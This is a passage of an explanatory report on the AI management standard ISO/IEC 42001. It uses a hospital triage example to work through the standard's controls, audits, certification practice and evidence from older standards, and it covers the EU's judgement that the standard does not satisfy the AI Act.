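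The trial results for the oldest patients are less conclusive than they appear in the table. Four misses among 200 patients are compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.8 to 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the hospital cannot be sure that it meets its 3 percent limit for this group. ISO/IEC 42001 requires valid results but sets no minimum sample size. Auditors might therefore disagree about whether this trial is large enough, and a careful one might ask for more patients.

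### The 38 controls of Annex A

A control is any measure that changes a risk, such as a policy, a check or a technical device. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings. Guides usually count one objective for each heading, although the life cycle heading has two. After choosing its controls, the organisation must compare them with this list to make sure it has not overlooked any that it needs.

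| Heading | Controls | What the hospital does, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Reviews its AI policy every January |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Gives staff a confidential way to report concerns about the model |
| Resources | 5 | Lists the data, software, computers and skills that the model depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Keeps its impact assessments for ten years |
| Life cycle of the AI system | 9 | Tests every new version before use and logs every output |
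| Data | 5 | Sets a maximum share of patient records with missing vital signs |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Tells patients about the model and gives them an address for complaints |
| Use | 3 | Does not use the model for children, because the supplier designed it for adults |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Requires 30 days' notice of updates in its contract with the supplier |

Most of these controls require the organisation to define, document or assess something but do not specify its content. For example, the organisation must document data quality requirements and ensure that its data meet them, but it decides what the requirements are. None of the 38 controls specifically addresses human oversight of AI decisions, which Annex B covers only as guidance. SC 42 has been preparing a separate document on that subject.

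#### Leaving out a control

An organisation does not have to use every control in the annex, but it must produce a statement of applicability that lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an organisation can justify excluding a control on the grounds that the risk assessment found it unnecessary or that no external requirement calls for it. Leaving out a control that a law requires will be hard to defend. The organisation may also add controls that are not in the annex.

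The hospital includes 35 controls and excludes three that cover work the supplier does. Two of the excluded controls concern how an organisation manages AI development, and the third concerns preparing data for machine learning. The hospital first planned to exclude the control on documenting design too, but kept it because the hospital itself had changed the model's alert score. It also adds the rule that a doctor sees every patient over 80.

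Under this arrangement, a hospital that buys a model and a laboratory that trains one can use the same list. But two organisations that conform to the standard may apply quite different controls. An outsider needs the statement of applicability to find out which controls an organisation applies, and the organisation decides when it is appropriate to share information about them.

### Support, operation and records (clauses 7 and 8)

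Clause 7 requires adequate resources and competent staff. People who work for the organisation must know its AI policy and what follows if they do not meet the requirements. The organisation must also decide what to communicate about its AI management, when, how and to whom. Clause 8 requires it to carry out its plans and to repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. It must also control outside products and services that affect its AI management, so a hospital that uses a supplier's model remains responsible for managing it.

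Both clauses generate records. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, a guide to the Australian edition, lists the documents that an organisation would typically maintain. In the hospital's case they include:

- the scope, the AI policy and the assignment of responsibilities
- the three risk limits, with the reasons for each
- the risk and impact assessments, including the trial results
- the treatment plan, with the managers' signatures, and the statement of applicability
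- training records for the 60 nurses who work with the model
- an event log with about 50,000 entries a year, each showing the time, the data that the model received, its label and any decision by a nurse to overrule it.

The hospital needs logs to check the model later, for example to establish whether a patient waited because of the model or because a nurse had overruled it. Annex A requires the organisation to decide when to record events, and it must record them at least while the system is in use. How long it keeps the logs depends on the system's purpose, the organisation's own rules and the law.

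### Monitoring, audit and correction (clauses 9 and 10)

Under clause 9 the organisation decides what to measure, how and when. Each quarter the hospital checks which of the patients it told to wait turned out to be emergencies. It sees about 1,250 emergencies a quarter. In the first quarter it misses 14, or 1.1 percent, as expected from the trial. In the second it misses 30, or 2.4 percent, which is over its limit.

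Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct the problem and deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether similar problems exist elsewhere, and review whether its action worked. The hospital contacts the 30 patients or their families. It then finds in the event log that an update to its patient record software had stopped sending some blood oxygen readings to the model. It restores the readings and requires staff to retest the model after any change to the software that supplies its data. In the third quarter the hospital misses 15 emergencies, or 1.2 percent.

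The hospital's management system can still conform to the standard even if the limit is exceeded. The standard allows for things going wrong, but requires the organisation to notice and respond. If the hospital had ignored the 30 cases, or had never looked for them, it would have breached clauses 9 and 10.

The organisation must also audit itself at planned intervals. The auditors may be employees or outsiders, but the organisation must choose them so that the audit is objective and impartial. The hospital gives the task to a member of its finance department, who samples 20 nurses and finds that three have no training record. Top management must then review the whole system, including audit results, monitoring data and past corrections, and record its decisions. The standard requires these internal checks, but certification is optional. The rules for certification bodies are in ISO/IEC 42006.

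### What Annexes B, C and D add

**Annex B** gives guidance on each of the 38 controls and takes up almost half of the document. It is much more specific than Annex A. For example, it recommends that processes for reporting concerns include anonymity, qualified staff and protection from reprisals. For testing, it recommends documented criteria, such as acceptable error rates, and a comparison with how well people or older systems do the same task. An organisation must consider this guidance when it implements its controls, but it may change the guidance or use its own approach without justifying this in the statement of applicability.

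One example in Annex B shows how much this leaves open. An organisation may decide that the F1 score is a suitable measure of performance and then set the value that its system must reach. The F1 score combines two quantities: the share of real emergencies that the system catches, and the share of its alarms that are real. With TP for emergencies caught, FP for false alarms and FN for emergencies missed, the formula is:

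F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

At the supplier's default setting, the hospital's trial has an F1 score of 1,900 / (1,900 + 900 + 50), or 0.67. With all the safety measures in place, the score is 1,978 / (1,978 + 1,710 + 11), or 0.53. A higher score is better, so a hospital that relied on F1 would have kept the default setting and missed more than four times as many emergencies. F1 gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed emergency, which makes little sense in an emergency department. Annex B advises organisations to consider the effects of each type of error when they choose a measure, but the choice is theirs, and it can matter more than the value they set.

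**Annex C** is informative. It lists 11 possible objectives, including fairness, safety, privacy and accountability, and seven sources of risk, such as poor training data, faulty hardware and a high level of automation. It gives no probabilities and does not rank the risks. The hospital can use it as a checklist.

**Annex D**, also informative, covers using the standard in different sectors and together with other management system standards. It names health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy as examples. It says an organisation should manage matters such as safety and security across the whole system, because an AI system contains more than AI. The hospital might combine ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001 to protect patient records. The supplier might combine it with ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices.

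### Two hospitals, two limits

Suppose a second hospital of the same size buys the same model. Its managers want shorter queues and set a limit of 8 percent for missed emergencies, or 400 patients a year. They set no separate limit for older patients. Since the model misses 5 percent of emergencies at its default setting, this hospital can use it as delivered, without the extra checks by nurses and doctors. It can expect to miss 250 emergencies a year, compared with 55 at the first hospital.

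Both hospitals can conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The second must still do an impact assessment, which should reveal that the model misses one in ten emergencies among patients over 80. Its managers must then accept that risk and record that they have. If they also follow the remaining clauses, an auditor has no number in the standard to overrule them with. The auditor could object if the limit conflicted with the hospital's own policy, a contract or the law, because the policy must commit the hospital to meeting applicable requirements.

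The stricter hospital may look less safe in an audit. When it missed 2.4 percent of emergencies in one quarter, it had to record a problem, investigate and take corrective action. The second hospital misses twice that share every quarter but doesn't have to take corrective action, because its limit is looser. The number of problems an audit finds is therefore a poor way to compare the safety of two organisations unless their limits are known.

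The process still has some value for patients of the second hospital. Without it, the managers might never have measured how many emergencies the model misses. The hospital now has a figure, a signature and an event log that a regulator, a court or a new chief executive could use. In the standard's introduction, ISO/IEC similarly claim only that conformity can generate evidence of responsibility and accountability. ISO goes further in an online summary, saying that the standard sets requirements "to ensure ethical, transparent, and secure AI use". The requirements do not support that claim, since fairness and transparency are among the objectives that an organisation may choose for itself.

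### What the standard leaves out

*Performance thresholds.* No clause or annex sets a maximum error rate, a minimum accuracy or a largest acceptable difference between groups of people. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard also has no classification of AI failures and no method for scoring risks. The paper proposes its own scoring system, based on more than 1,200 recorded incidents sorted into 29 groups of technical weaknesses. A common score would make it easier to compare the two hospitals, but somebody would still have to decide which score is too high.

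*Limits on capability.* The standard applies the same way to a company that trains frontier models as it does to the hospital. It sets no level of ability, model size or computing power beyond which a company must stop training or withhold a model. The company must have requirements to meet before deployment, but it writes them itself.

A company's impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 must cover foreseeable misuse, so it could hardly ignore the possibility that a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack. But the standard prescribes no test for this. The AI-specific security threats named in Annex B are attacks on the model: data poisoning (tampering with training data), model stealing and model inversion (extracting training data from a model). The annex also mentions the misuse of AI to spread disinformation but names no test for it.

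Under the controls in Annex A, an organisation must give users the information they need about a system, provide a way for people to report harm, and have a plan for telling users about incidents. The standard gives the public no right to see the risk criteria, test results, impact assessment or statement of applicability. A patient choosing between the two hospitals might therefore never learn that one accepts four times as many missed emergencies as the other.

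ISO/IEC 42001 gives reasons why AI may need special management, for instance that some systems change their behaviour as they learn. It does not estimate how likely any harm is, how fast capabilities are growing or how well safeguards work. Even widespread adoption would not necessarily produce shared answers to these questions, because each organisation assesses its own systems by its own criteria and can keep the results private.

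SC 42 is working on some of these subjects in separate documents. In June 2026, ISO listed a framework for describing the methods and capabilities of AI systems at the enquiry stage and guidance on the risks of generative AI at the committee stage. A specification for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001 were at an early stage. The list contained no revision of ISO/IEC 42001. Until SC 42 revises the standard, an organisation can conform to it without using any of the new documents.

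### Does it have to fit everyone?

The drafters explain this openness by the range of organisations the standard must serve, since it applies to any organisation "regardless of size, type and nature". A note in clause 6 says that sectors define risk differently, and leaves each organisation to adopt a view of risk that suits its context. ISO/IEC also mention the need to balance governance with innovation. Muhammad and colleagues similarly conclude that AI standards and regulatory guidelines deliberately omit strict scoring models to give organisations flexibility.

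There is good reason not to set one error rate for all AI. A 2 percent limit would be needlessly strict for a system that recommends films and far too loose for one that controls a train's brakes. A single limit could do harm even among hospitals. In a remote hospital with few trained nurses, staff might miss 10 percent of emergencies without a model. A model that missed 8 percent would save lives there, but a universal 2 percent limit would prohibit it. Open wording also lets the standard cover new technology, so the hospital could follow the same clauses if it replaced its model with a kind of chatbot that did not exist when SC 42 wrote them.

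But standards bodies can also deal with variety by adding sector standards to a general one. IEC, for example, sets detailed safety limits for kettles that do not apply to other appliances. In 2021 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 was considering extensions of ISO/IEC 42001 for particular sectors, but none appeared in its list of projects five years later. An extension for emergency medicine could set a maximum rate of missed emergencies, or at least require hospitals to justify using a model that performs worse than their nurses.

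The need to fit every organisation is an even weaker explanation for why the standard does not require disclosure. A film service, a hospital and a bank could all follow a rule to publish the risk limits they have chosen, because the rule would not dictate those limits. There are arguments against such a rule, since a defence ministry has secrets, a small firm has little time, and some test results could help attackers. But an organisation could justify withholding the information, just as it now justifies leaving out a control under the standard.

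SC 42 could in the same way add a 39th control, requiring developers to test their models for abilities that could cause severe harm. The hospital would exclude it with a single sentence in its statement of applicability, but a frontier laboratory would find it very hard to do so. The standard's wide scope therefore does not prevent such a control. It was more likely left out because in 2023 there were no agreed test methods for the drafters to refer to, and because many national bodies would have had to support a requirement that concerned only a few companies.

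As Dhiman observes, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to context, contracts or the law to define which risks are high or unacceptable. If a health ministry limited missed emergencies to 2 percent, the second hospital would have to tighten its own limit or break its commitment to meet applicable requirements. The ministry could then check compliance using the measurements and records the hospital already had because of the standard. The EU has set requirements of this kind in its AI Act and asked for a separate quality-management standard to go with them.

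## 2024 to 2026: certification and the evidence on what it shows

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is optional, but companies use the certificates to reassure customers and regulators. A certificate's value as evidence depends on how the auditor works, which activities the certificate covers and whether certified organisations behave differently from others.

### The chain behind a certificate

The client chooses a certification body and pays for the audit. The certification body appoints the auditors, and other staff review the audit report and decide whether to issue the certificate. The accreditation bodies that oversee certification bodies evaluate one another so that a certificate from one country is accepted in others. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which took over from the International Accreditation Forum in January 2026, runs this arrangement.

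Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is recent. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certification body for the standard, MHM Advisory, in 2025. DQS (2026), a certification body based in Frankfurt, announced in February 2026 that the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited it. BSI (2026), already accredited by UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands, followed in March.

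Some of these organisations have more than one role. BSI votes on ISO standards as Britain's national body and also sells audits against them. ANAB belongs to ANSI, which runs the secretariat of SC 42. The Standards Council of Canada is an accreditation body and Canada's member of ISO. This gives some national bodies a commercial interest in standards that lead to certification. It does not prove that their audits are lenient, and three accreditation bodies check BSI's work.

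### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

Every body that certifies management systems must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 supplements that standard with rules for AI (ISO, 2025). ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the first certificates relied on the general rules and any additional requirements from accreditation bodies.

The final draft from January 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) has strict rules on conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections. It may check whether a client is ready for an audit and teach public courses that give only generic information. During the audit, it may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a specific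 solution. An auditor could tell the hospital from the earlier example that its event log is hard to search, but not which software to buy.

The draft also requires the certification body's staff to know about AI methods and tools, legal obligations, and the client's sector and products. The auditors can pool their knowledge, since few people are experts in both medicine and machine learning. The certification body defines the criteria and the depth of knowledge it expects, and the accreditation body can examine its choices. Two certification bodies might therefore send teams with quite different expertise to the same hospital.

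Certification bodies need insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. It covers damage that arises when a client breaches its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC specify that this is not product liability cover, so it is not meant to compensate, for example, patients harmed by a faulty model.

The edition that ISO/IEC (2025) published in July has a binding annex on the length of audits. The final draft based this length on the number of people involved in the life cycle of the client's AI systems, with factors for adjusting the result. Headcount is a practical way to estimate how much there is to check, but it predicts danger poorly because a small research team can build a far more capable model than a large hospital uses.

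### How an audit samples the evidence

The first audit has two stages, which KPMG, which sells such audits, calls a documentation audit and an implementation audit. At the hospital, the auditors would first read the scope, the AI policy, the risk limits and the statement of applicability. They would then visit the emergency department, interview nurses and compare the written procedures with what people do. Surveillance audits follow in the second and third years. To keep its certificate after that, the client needs a recertification audit, which starts a new three-year cycle.

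Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors classify nonconformities as major or minor. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the certification body must verify that the client has corrected it before issuing a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the client's plan to correct it.

Auditors read only some of the records, so they can miss problems. Suppose that six of the hospital's 60 nurses have no training record, and an auditor picks eight nurses at random. The probability that all eight have a record is:

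(54/60) × (53/59) × … × (47/53) ≈ 0.41

The auditor would therefore miss the problem in about two out of five audits. Detecting rare faults requires much larger samples. If 1 percent of event log entries were incomplete, the auditor would have to read about 300 entries for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one incomplete entry.

Experienced auditors improve their odds of finding faults by choosing what to check, such as the log of a busy night or the training records of nurses who joined last month. However, the share of faults in such a sample cannot be used to estimate the share in the whole hospital.

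Auditors also do not normally run the client's AI system on their own test cases. They can check that the hospital tested its model on 10,000 past visits, that the test followed the hospital's procedure and that managers acted on the results, but the figure of 1.1 percent for missed emergencies would still come from the hospital.

A yearly audit is also slow compared with how quickly AI systems change. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, points out that providers alter models and their instructions after release. A regulator may inspect one system and find a different one in use the following week. A management system audit handles this better than a single product test, because the auditor can check whether the client reassesses its risks after each significant change. But these reassessments protect people only if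 the client continues them after the audit.

### Impact assessments and ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI system impact assessment, so an auditor must check that the client has done one. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, advises on how to do it. It covers the process, including when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible for it and approve the results, and when to review them. It also covers the content: the system's intended uses, its data and model, the setting in which people will use it, who may be affected, and the likely benefits and harms. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online guide, recommends ISO/IEC 42005 as the operational guide for this part of an AI management system.

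The hospital could use ISO/IEC 42005 to plan its assessment of the model that sorts emergency patients. It would describe the emergency department as well as the software, since the same model may do more harm on an understaffed night shift than in a quiet clinic. It would list benefits, such as shorter waits, alongside harms, such as missed emergencies among patients over 80. It would decide in advance which changes, such as a new model version, should trigger another assessment.

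No organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42005, because it contains only recommendations and no requirements. If the hospital ignored it and designed its own impact assessment, it could still pass an audit against ISO/IEC 42001. If it followed the guidance closely, it would have a better assessment but no additional certificate.

An auditor can more easily check that an assessment has all its parts than judge whether its conclusions are right. This difficulty also arises outside ISO. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005, and concluded that organisations get detailed instructions on how to structure risk assessments but too little practical guidance on carrying them out. This conclusion applies to the documents as a group and does not single out ISO/IEC 42005.

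### How many certificates there are

ISO's yearly survey of certificates included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition. The survey counts certificates from accredited certification bodies that were valid on 31 December 2025. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards covered, and gives separate figures for the three largest.

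| Standard | Subject | Certificates | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,611,729 | 2,419,972 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 739,390 | 1,246,566 |
| ISO 45001 | Health and safety at work | 599,532 | 1,011,191 |
| All others, including ISO/IEC 42001 | Various | about 330,000 | about 570,000 |

The last row, a tenth of the total, is what remains after subtracting the three largest standards. It gives only an upper limit for AI certificates, because it combines ISO/IEC 42001 with longer-established standards. The 2020 survey already covered information security, food safety, medical devices and energy, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021).

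The survey leaves out certificates from unaccredited bodies, so more organisations may claim to be certified than it counts. Checking a particular claim can be difficult. The global database IAF CertSearch lists accredited certificates, but *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, published by the German accreditation body DAkkS, states that DAkkS does not require certification bodies to use it. DAkkS also warns that publishing certificate data there voluntarily may be inadmissible under accreditation law. A German company missing from the database may therefore still have a valid certificate.

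### What AI developers' certificates cover

Several leading AI companies have certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, announced in November 2024 that it was the first major cloud provider with accredited certification. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, obtained its certificate in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook. Both companies obtained theirs before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Microsoft and Google have also announced certificates for some of their AI products.

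The scope that AWS announced consisted of four services:

- Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use language models from several companies
- Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

The certificate did not cover AWS's other services or the rest of Amazon, including its Alexa voice assistant and warehouse robots. The scope of a certificate can change, so buyers should check AWS's current list of certified services.

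The audit of Bedrock covers how AWS manages the service. Some of the models Bedrock offers come from other developers, including Anthropic, and the audit does not cover how those developers trained their models or decided that they were safe to release. Nor does it cover what customers build. A bank that uses Bedrock to assess loan applications has to manage the risk of discrimination itself, and it cannot rely on AWS's certificate to show that it has done so.

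AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings", meaning the auditors reported no breach of the standard in what they examined. As with the two hospitals, this result does not show how often any of the four services makes mistakes.

### Few studies of ISO/IEC 42001 itself

There is very little direct evidence of what ISO/IEC 42001 changes in practice. Most writing on the standard explains its clauses, compares it with other frameworks or advises companies on how to get certified. To find out whether it reduces harm, researchers would need to follow organisations before and after certification and compare them with similar uncertified organisations.

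The broader research on AI accountability has the same weakness. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and March 2026, found 4,512 records and included 122 studies. Their review covered technical controls, human oversight, organisational governance and documentation, and related them to ISO/IEC 42001 and to laws. Researchers had argued for most of these measures without testing their effects. The UN Scientific Panel has also found that governance instruments are rarely tested.

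The effects of ISO/IEC 42001 are hard to test, partly because the standard is only three years old and partly because suitable measures and records are lacking. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared metrics for accountability. Technical researchers measure errors and bias, but governance researchers do not measure how well human oversight works or whether people who suffer harm get redress. Researchers could test older management system standards because public authorities have recorded factory emissions and workplace injuries for decades, but few comparable records exist for AI.

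### Evidence from older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO 14001 on environmental management and ISO 9001 on quality, and like them it lets each organisation set its own limits. Research on the two older standards is therefore the best available guide to what certification can achieve.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared compliance with the Clean Air Act at certified and uncertified facilities, using a sample of about 3,700 facilities in the United States and certification to ISO 14001. Facilities choose whether to certify, and those that already obey the law may be more willing to do so, so the study used a statistical model that estimates this choice together with the effect of certification. It concluded that certification improved compliance, and suggested that firms took costly steps to gain the good reputation attached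 to the standard.

This is encouraging for supporters of ISO/IEC 42001, particularly because the measure of success came from public regulators and not from the auditors. But the statistical correction depends on assumptions about why facilities certify, and it may not fully remove the difference between keen and reluctant firms. The facilities were also subject to a law with emission limits, inspections and penalties. The study therefore supports the idea that a management system helps organisations meet limits set by others, but it does not establish that one works where no such limits exist, as is still the case for many uses of AI.

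**Business results and injuries.** In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) followed nearly 1,000 companies in California over time, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

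Matching accounts for differences that researchers can observe, such as a company's size and industry, but it cannot rule out that better-managed companies are more likely to seek certification and would have done well anyway. The results also varied by outcome. Certified companies did clearly better commercially, but the evidence on safety was weak. A government concerned about public harm should not treat the commercial success of certified AI companies as evidence that they are safer.

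In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) found that facilities with ISO 14001 certificates differed widely in how thoroughly they had put the standard into practice. Facilities that had implemented it well had better environmental performance than certified facilities that had done less. Organisational researchers call this gap between formal policy and daily work "decoupling".

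The same could easily happen with AI. A company can write an impact assessment shortly before the audit, train the people the auditor is likely to interview, and leave its engineers to work as before. A good auditor may notice this, for example because the assessment changed nothing in the product. But an outsider who sees only the certificate cannot tell this company from one that uses its management system every week.

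*Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral et al., 2018) systematically reviewed 94 studies of the environmental management standard, most of which reported benefits for environmental management. However, much of this literature relies on questionnaires in which managers describe their own organisations, and managers who have spent money on certification have reason to say that it worked. The number of positive studies is therefore less persuasive than it looks, and studies that use official records deserve more weight.

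### Who pays the auditor

Because the client chooses and pays the certification body, a body that refuses too many certificates may lose business to a more lenient competitor. The ban on selling advice to clients does not remove this pressure.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested the effect of such incentives in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their experiment covered 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where the law required plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 percent.

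For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

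Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, differences between the plants cannot explain the result. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the result was due to payment alone. AI auditors also work under different conditions, since accreditation bodies supervise them and large certification bodies have reputations to protect. But their judgements are harder to check, because an accreditation body cannot easily repeat an auditor's assessment that a company's impact assessment was adequate, whereas anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again.

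### What a government can infer

A government can reasonably take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body as evidence that the organisation had a working management system for the activities covered by the certificate when the auditors visited. It cannot infer an error rate from the certificate, and it has little basis for concluding that certification caused any improvement.

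For some purposes, a government does not need to know whether certification makes companies more careful. Suppose 100 companies offer an AI system to a ministry, half of them careful and half careless. Certification is easier for the careful companies because they already keep most of the records, so 40 of them have a certificate, compared with 10 of the careless ones. If the ministry picks a certified supplier at random, it has an 80 percent chance of getting a careful one, compared with 50 percent if it picks from all 100, even if certification has changed nobody's behaviour. The ten careful companies without a certificate are excluded, and these may well be small firms that could not afford the audit.

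This advantage can disappear if the government makes certification compulsory. If all 100 companies then obtain a certificate, the chance that a certified supplier is careful falls back to 50 percent, unless certification makes some of the careless companies more careful. Compulsory certification also gives companies that would never have volunteered a reason to look for the cheapest and most lenient auditor. Evidence that certified firms perform better is therefore a stronger argument for using certificates in purchasing than for requiring them by law.

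A government that wants more from certification could copy parts of the Gujarat experiment, for example by assigning auditors itself or having a second team repeat some audits. It could also ask certified companies for their statements of applicability, risk limits and test results, which would reveal differences that the certificate does not show. To learn how a particular system performs, it needs tests of that system. ISO and IEC allow schemes that certify AI products to take an organisation's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account, so auditors do not have to check the same processes twice.

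## 2023 to 2026: how the European Union tested the international standards against its law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed by then, so the European Commission had to decide whether an international standard could supply that detail. It concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not, and European standards bodies wrote a replacement. Their work is the fullest test so far of whether international AI standards can be used to implement legal requirements.

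### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the details to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and national bodies vote in them too. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and the request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

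Article 40 of the AI Act applies this presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are put to a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

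In the earlier example, the provider is the supplier that sold the hospital its model. If the supplier follows a harmonised standard on quality management, a regulator must presume that it meets the legal requirements on that subject. The regulator can still rebut the presumption by showing what is missing. A supplier that does not follow the standard may still comply with the law, but it has to demonstrate this by its own means. The presumption does not cover the model's accuracy, which is a separate requirement.

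Under Article 43, applying harmonised standards in full also lets the provider of a biometric system, such as one that recognises faces, assess the system itself. Otherwise, the provider must pay an outside assessor, called a notified body.

ISO/IEC 42001 has become a European standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because a European standard is not automatically a harmonised one.

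### Two requests for AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent the two organisations its first request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry into this process. The AI Act did not become law until more than a year later, so the drafters had to work from a text that politicians were still negotiating. In 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with M/613, which follows the final Act.

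The requests cover the main duties for high-risk systems: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report on progress every six months and describe how they have involved small companies and civil society.

The Commission takes no part in the drafting, but seven of its officials have registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They advise the experts on what the law means. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope and structure of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

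### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the AI Office signalled that the international standard did not entirely match the Act as adopted. The Commission later compared the standard with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable because the standard's understanding of "risk" and overall objective differed from the Act's.

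ISO 31000, the general standard that SC 42 adapted for its guidance on AI risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be positive. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Article 9 specifies harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose the hospital's supplier could prevent 50 missed emergencies a year across all its customers by spending €2 million on a better model, and expects to pay €500,000 in compensation if it does nothing. A company that considers only its own objectives might accept the risk, since the improvement costs four times as much as the claims. Under Article 9, the supplier must eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible, so lower expected claims alone do not justify leaving the model as it is.

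The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 makes a company consider patients, but its managers may then weigh harm to patients against the company's other aims, which the Act does not allow.

The second ground is that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation govern its AI in general, whereas the system in Article 17 exists to ensure that each high-risk product complies with the Act. The Commission's reply gives no further detail, but comparing the standard with the Act shows how much they differ on each requirement.

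| Subject | What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system or its provider | What ISO/IEC 42001 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (Article 9) | Reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as far as technically feasible | Set risk criteria, treat risks and have managers approve what remains |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data that are as free of errors as possible | Set data quality requirements and meet them |
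| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Decide when to record events, at least while the system is in use |
| Information (Article 13) | State the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks in its instructions | Give users the information they need |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can override or stop it | No specific control, only guidance |
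| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare it | Choose a measure and a value to reach |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Include a strategy for complying with the Act, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents to authorities | Manage AI within a scope that the organisation chooses, and plan how to tell users about incidents |

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 only against Article 17. The other rows still matter because a provider's quality management system must include, among other things, its procedures for managing risk and data. A supplier could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with its triage model outside the management system's scope, but Article 17 requires the quality management system to cover that model.

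The AI Act sets no maximum error rate either. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is almost as open as the wording of ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU expected harmonised standards to make this more precise. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing these standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. ISO/IEC 42001 would fail the first criterion, since two hospitals with very different limits on missed emergencies can both conform to it. It also fits the last criterion poorly, but so would any standard for Article 17, because that article regulates how a company is run.

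The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, also advised on what the Act needed from standards. Its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published after the Act was adopted, sets out the key characteristics the JRC expected standards to have. The JRC had followed the work of JTC 21 for the Commission, and its staff took part in the review of February 2025.

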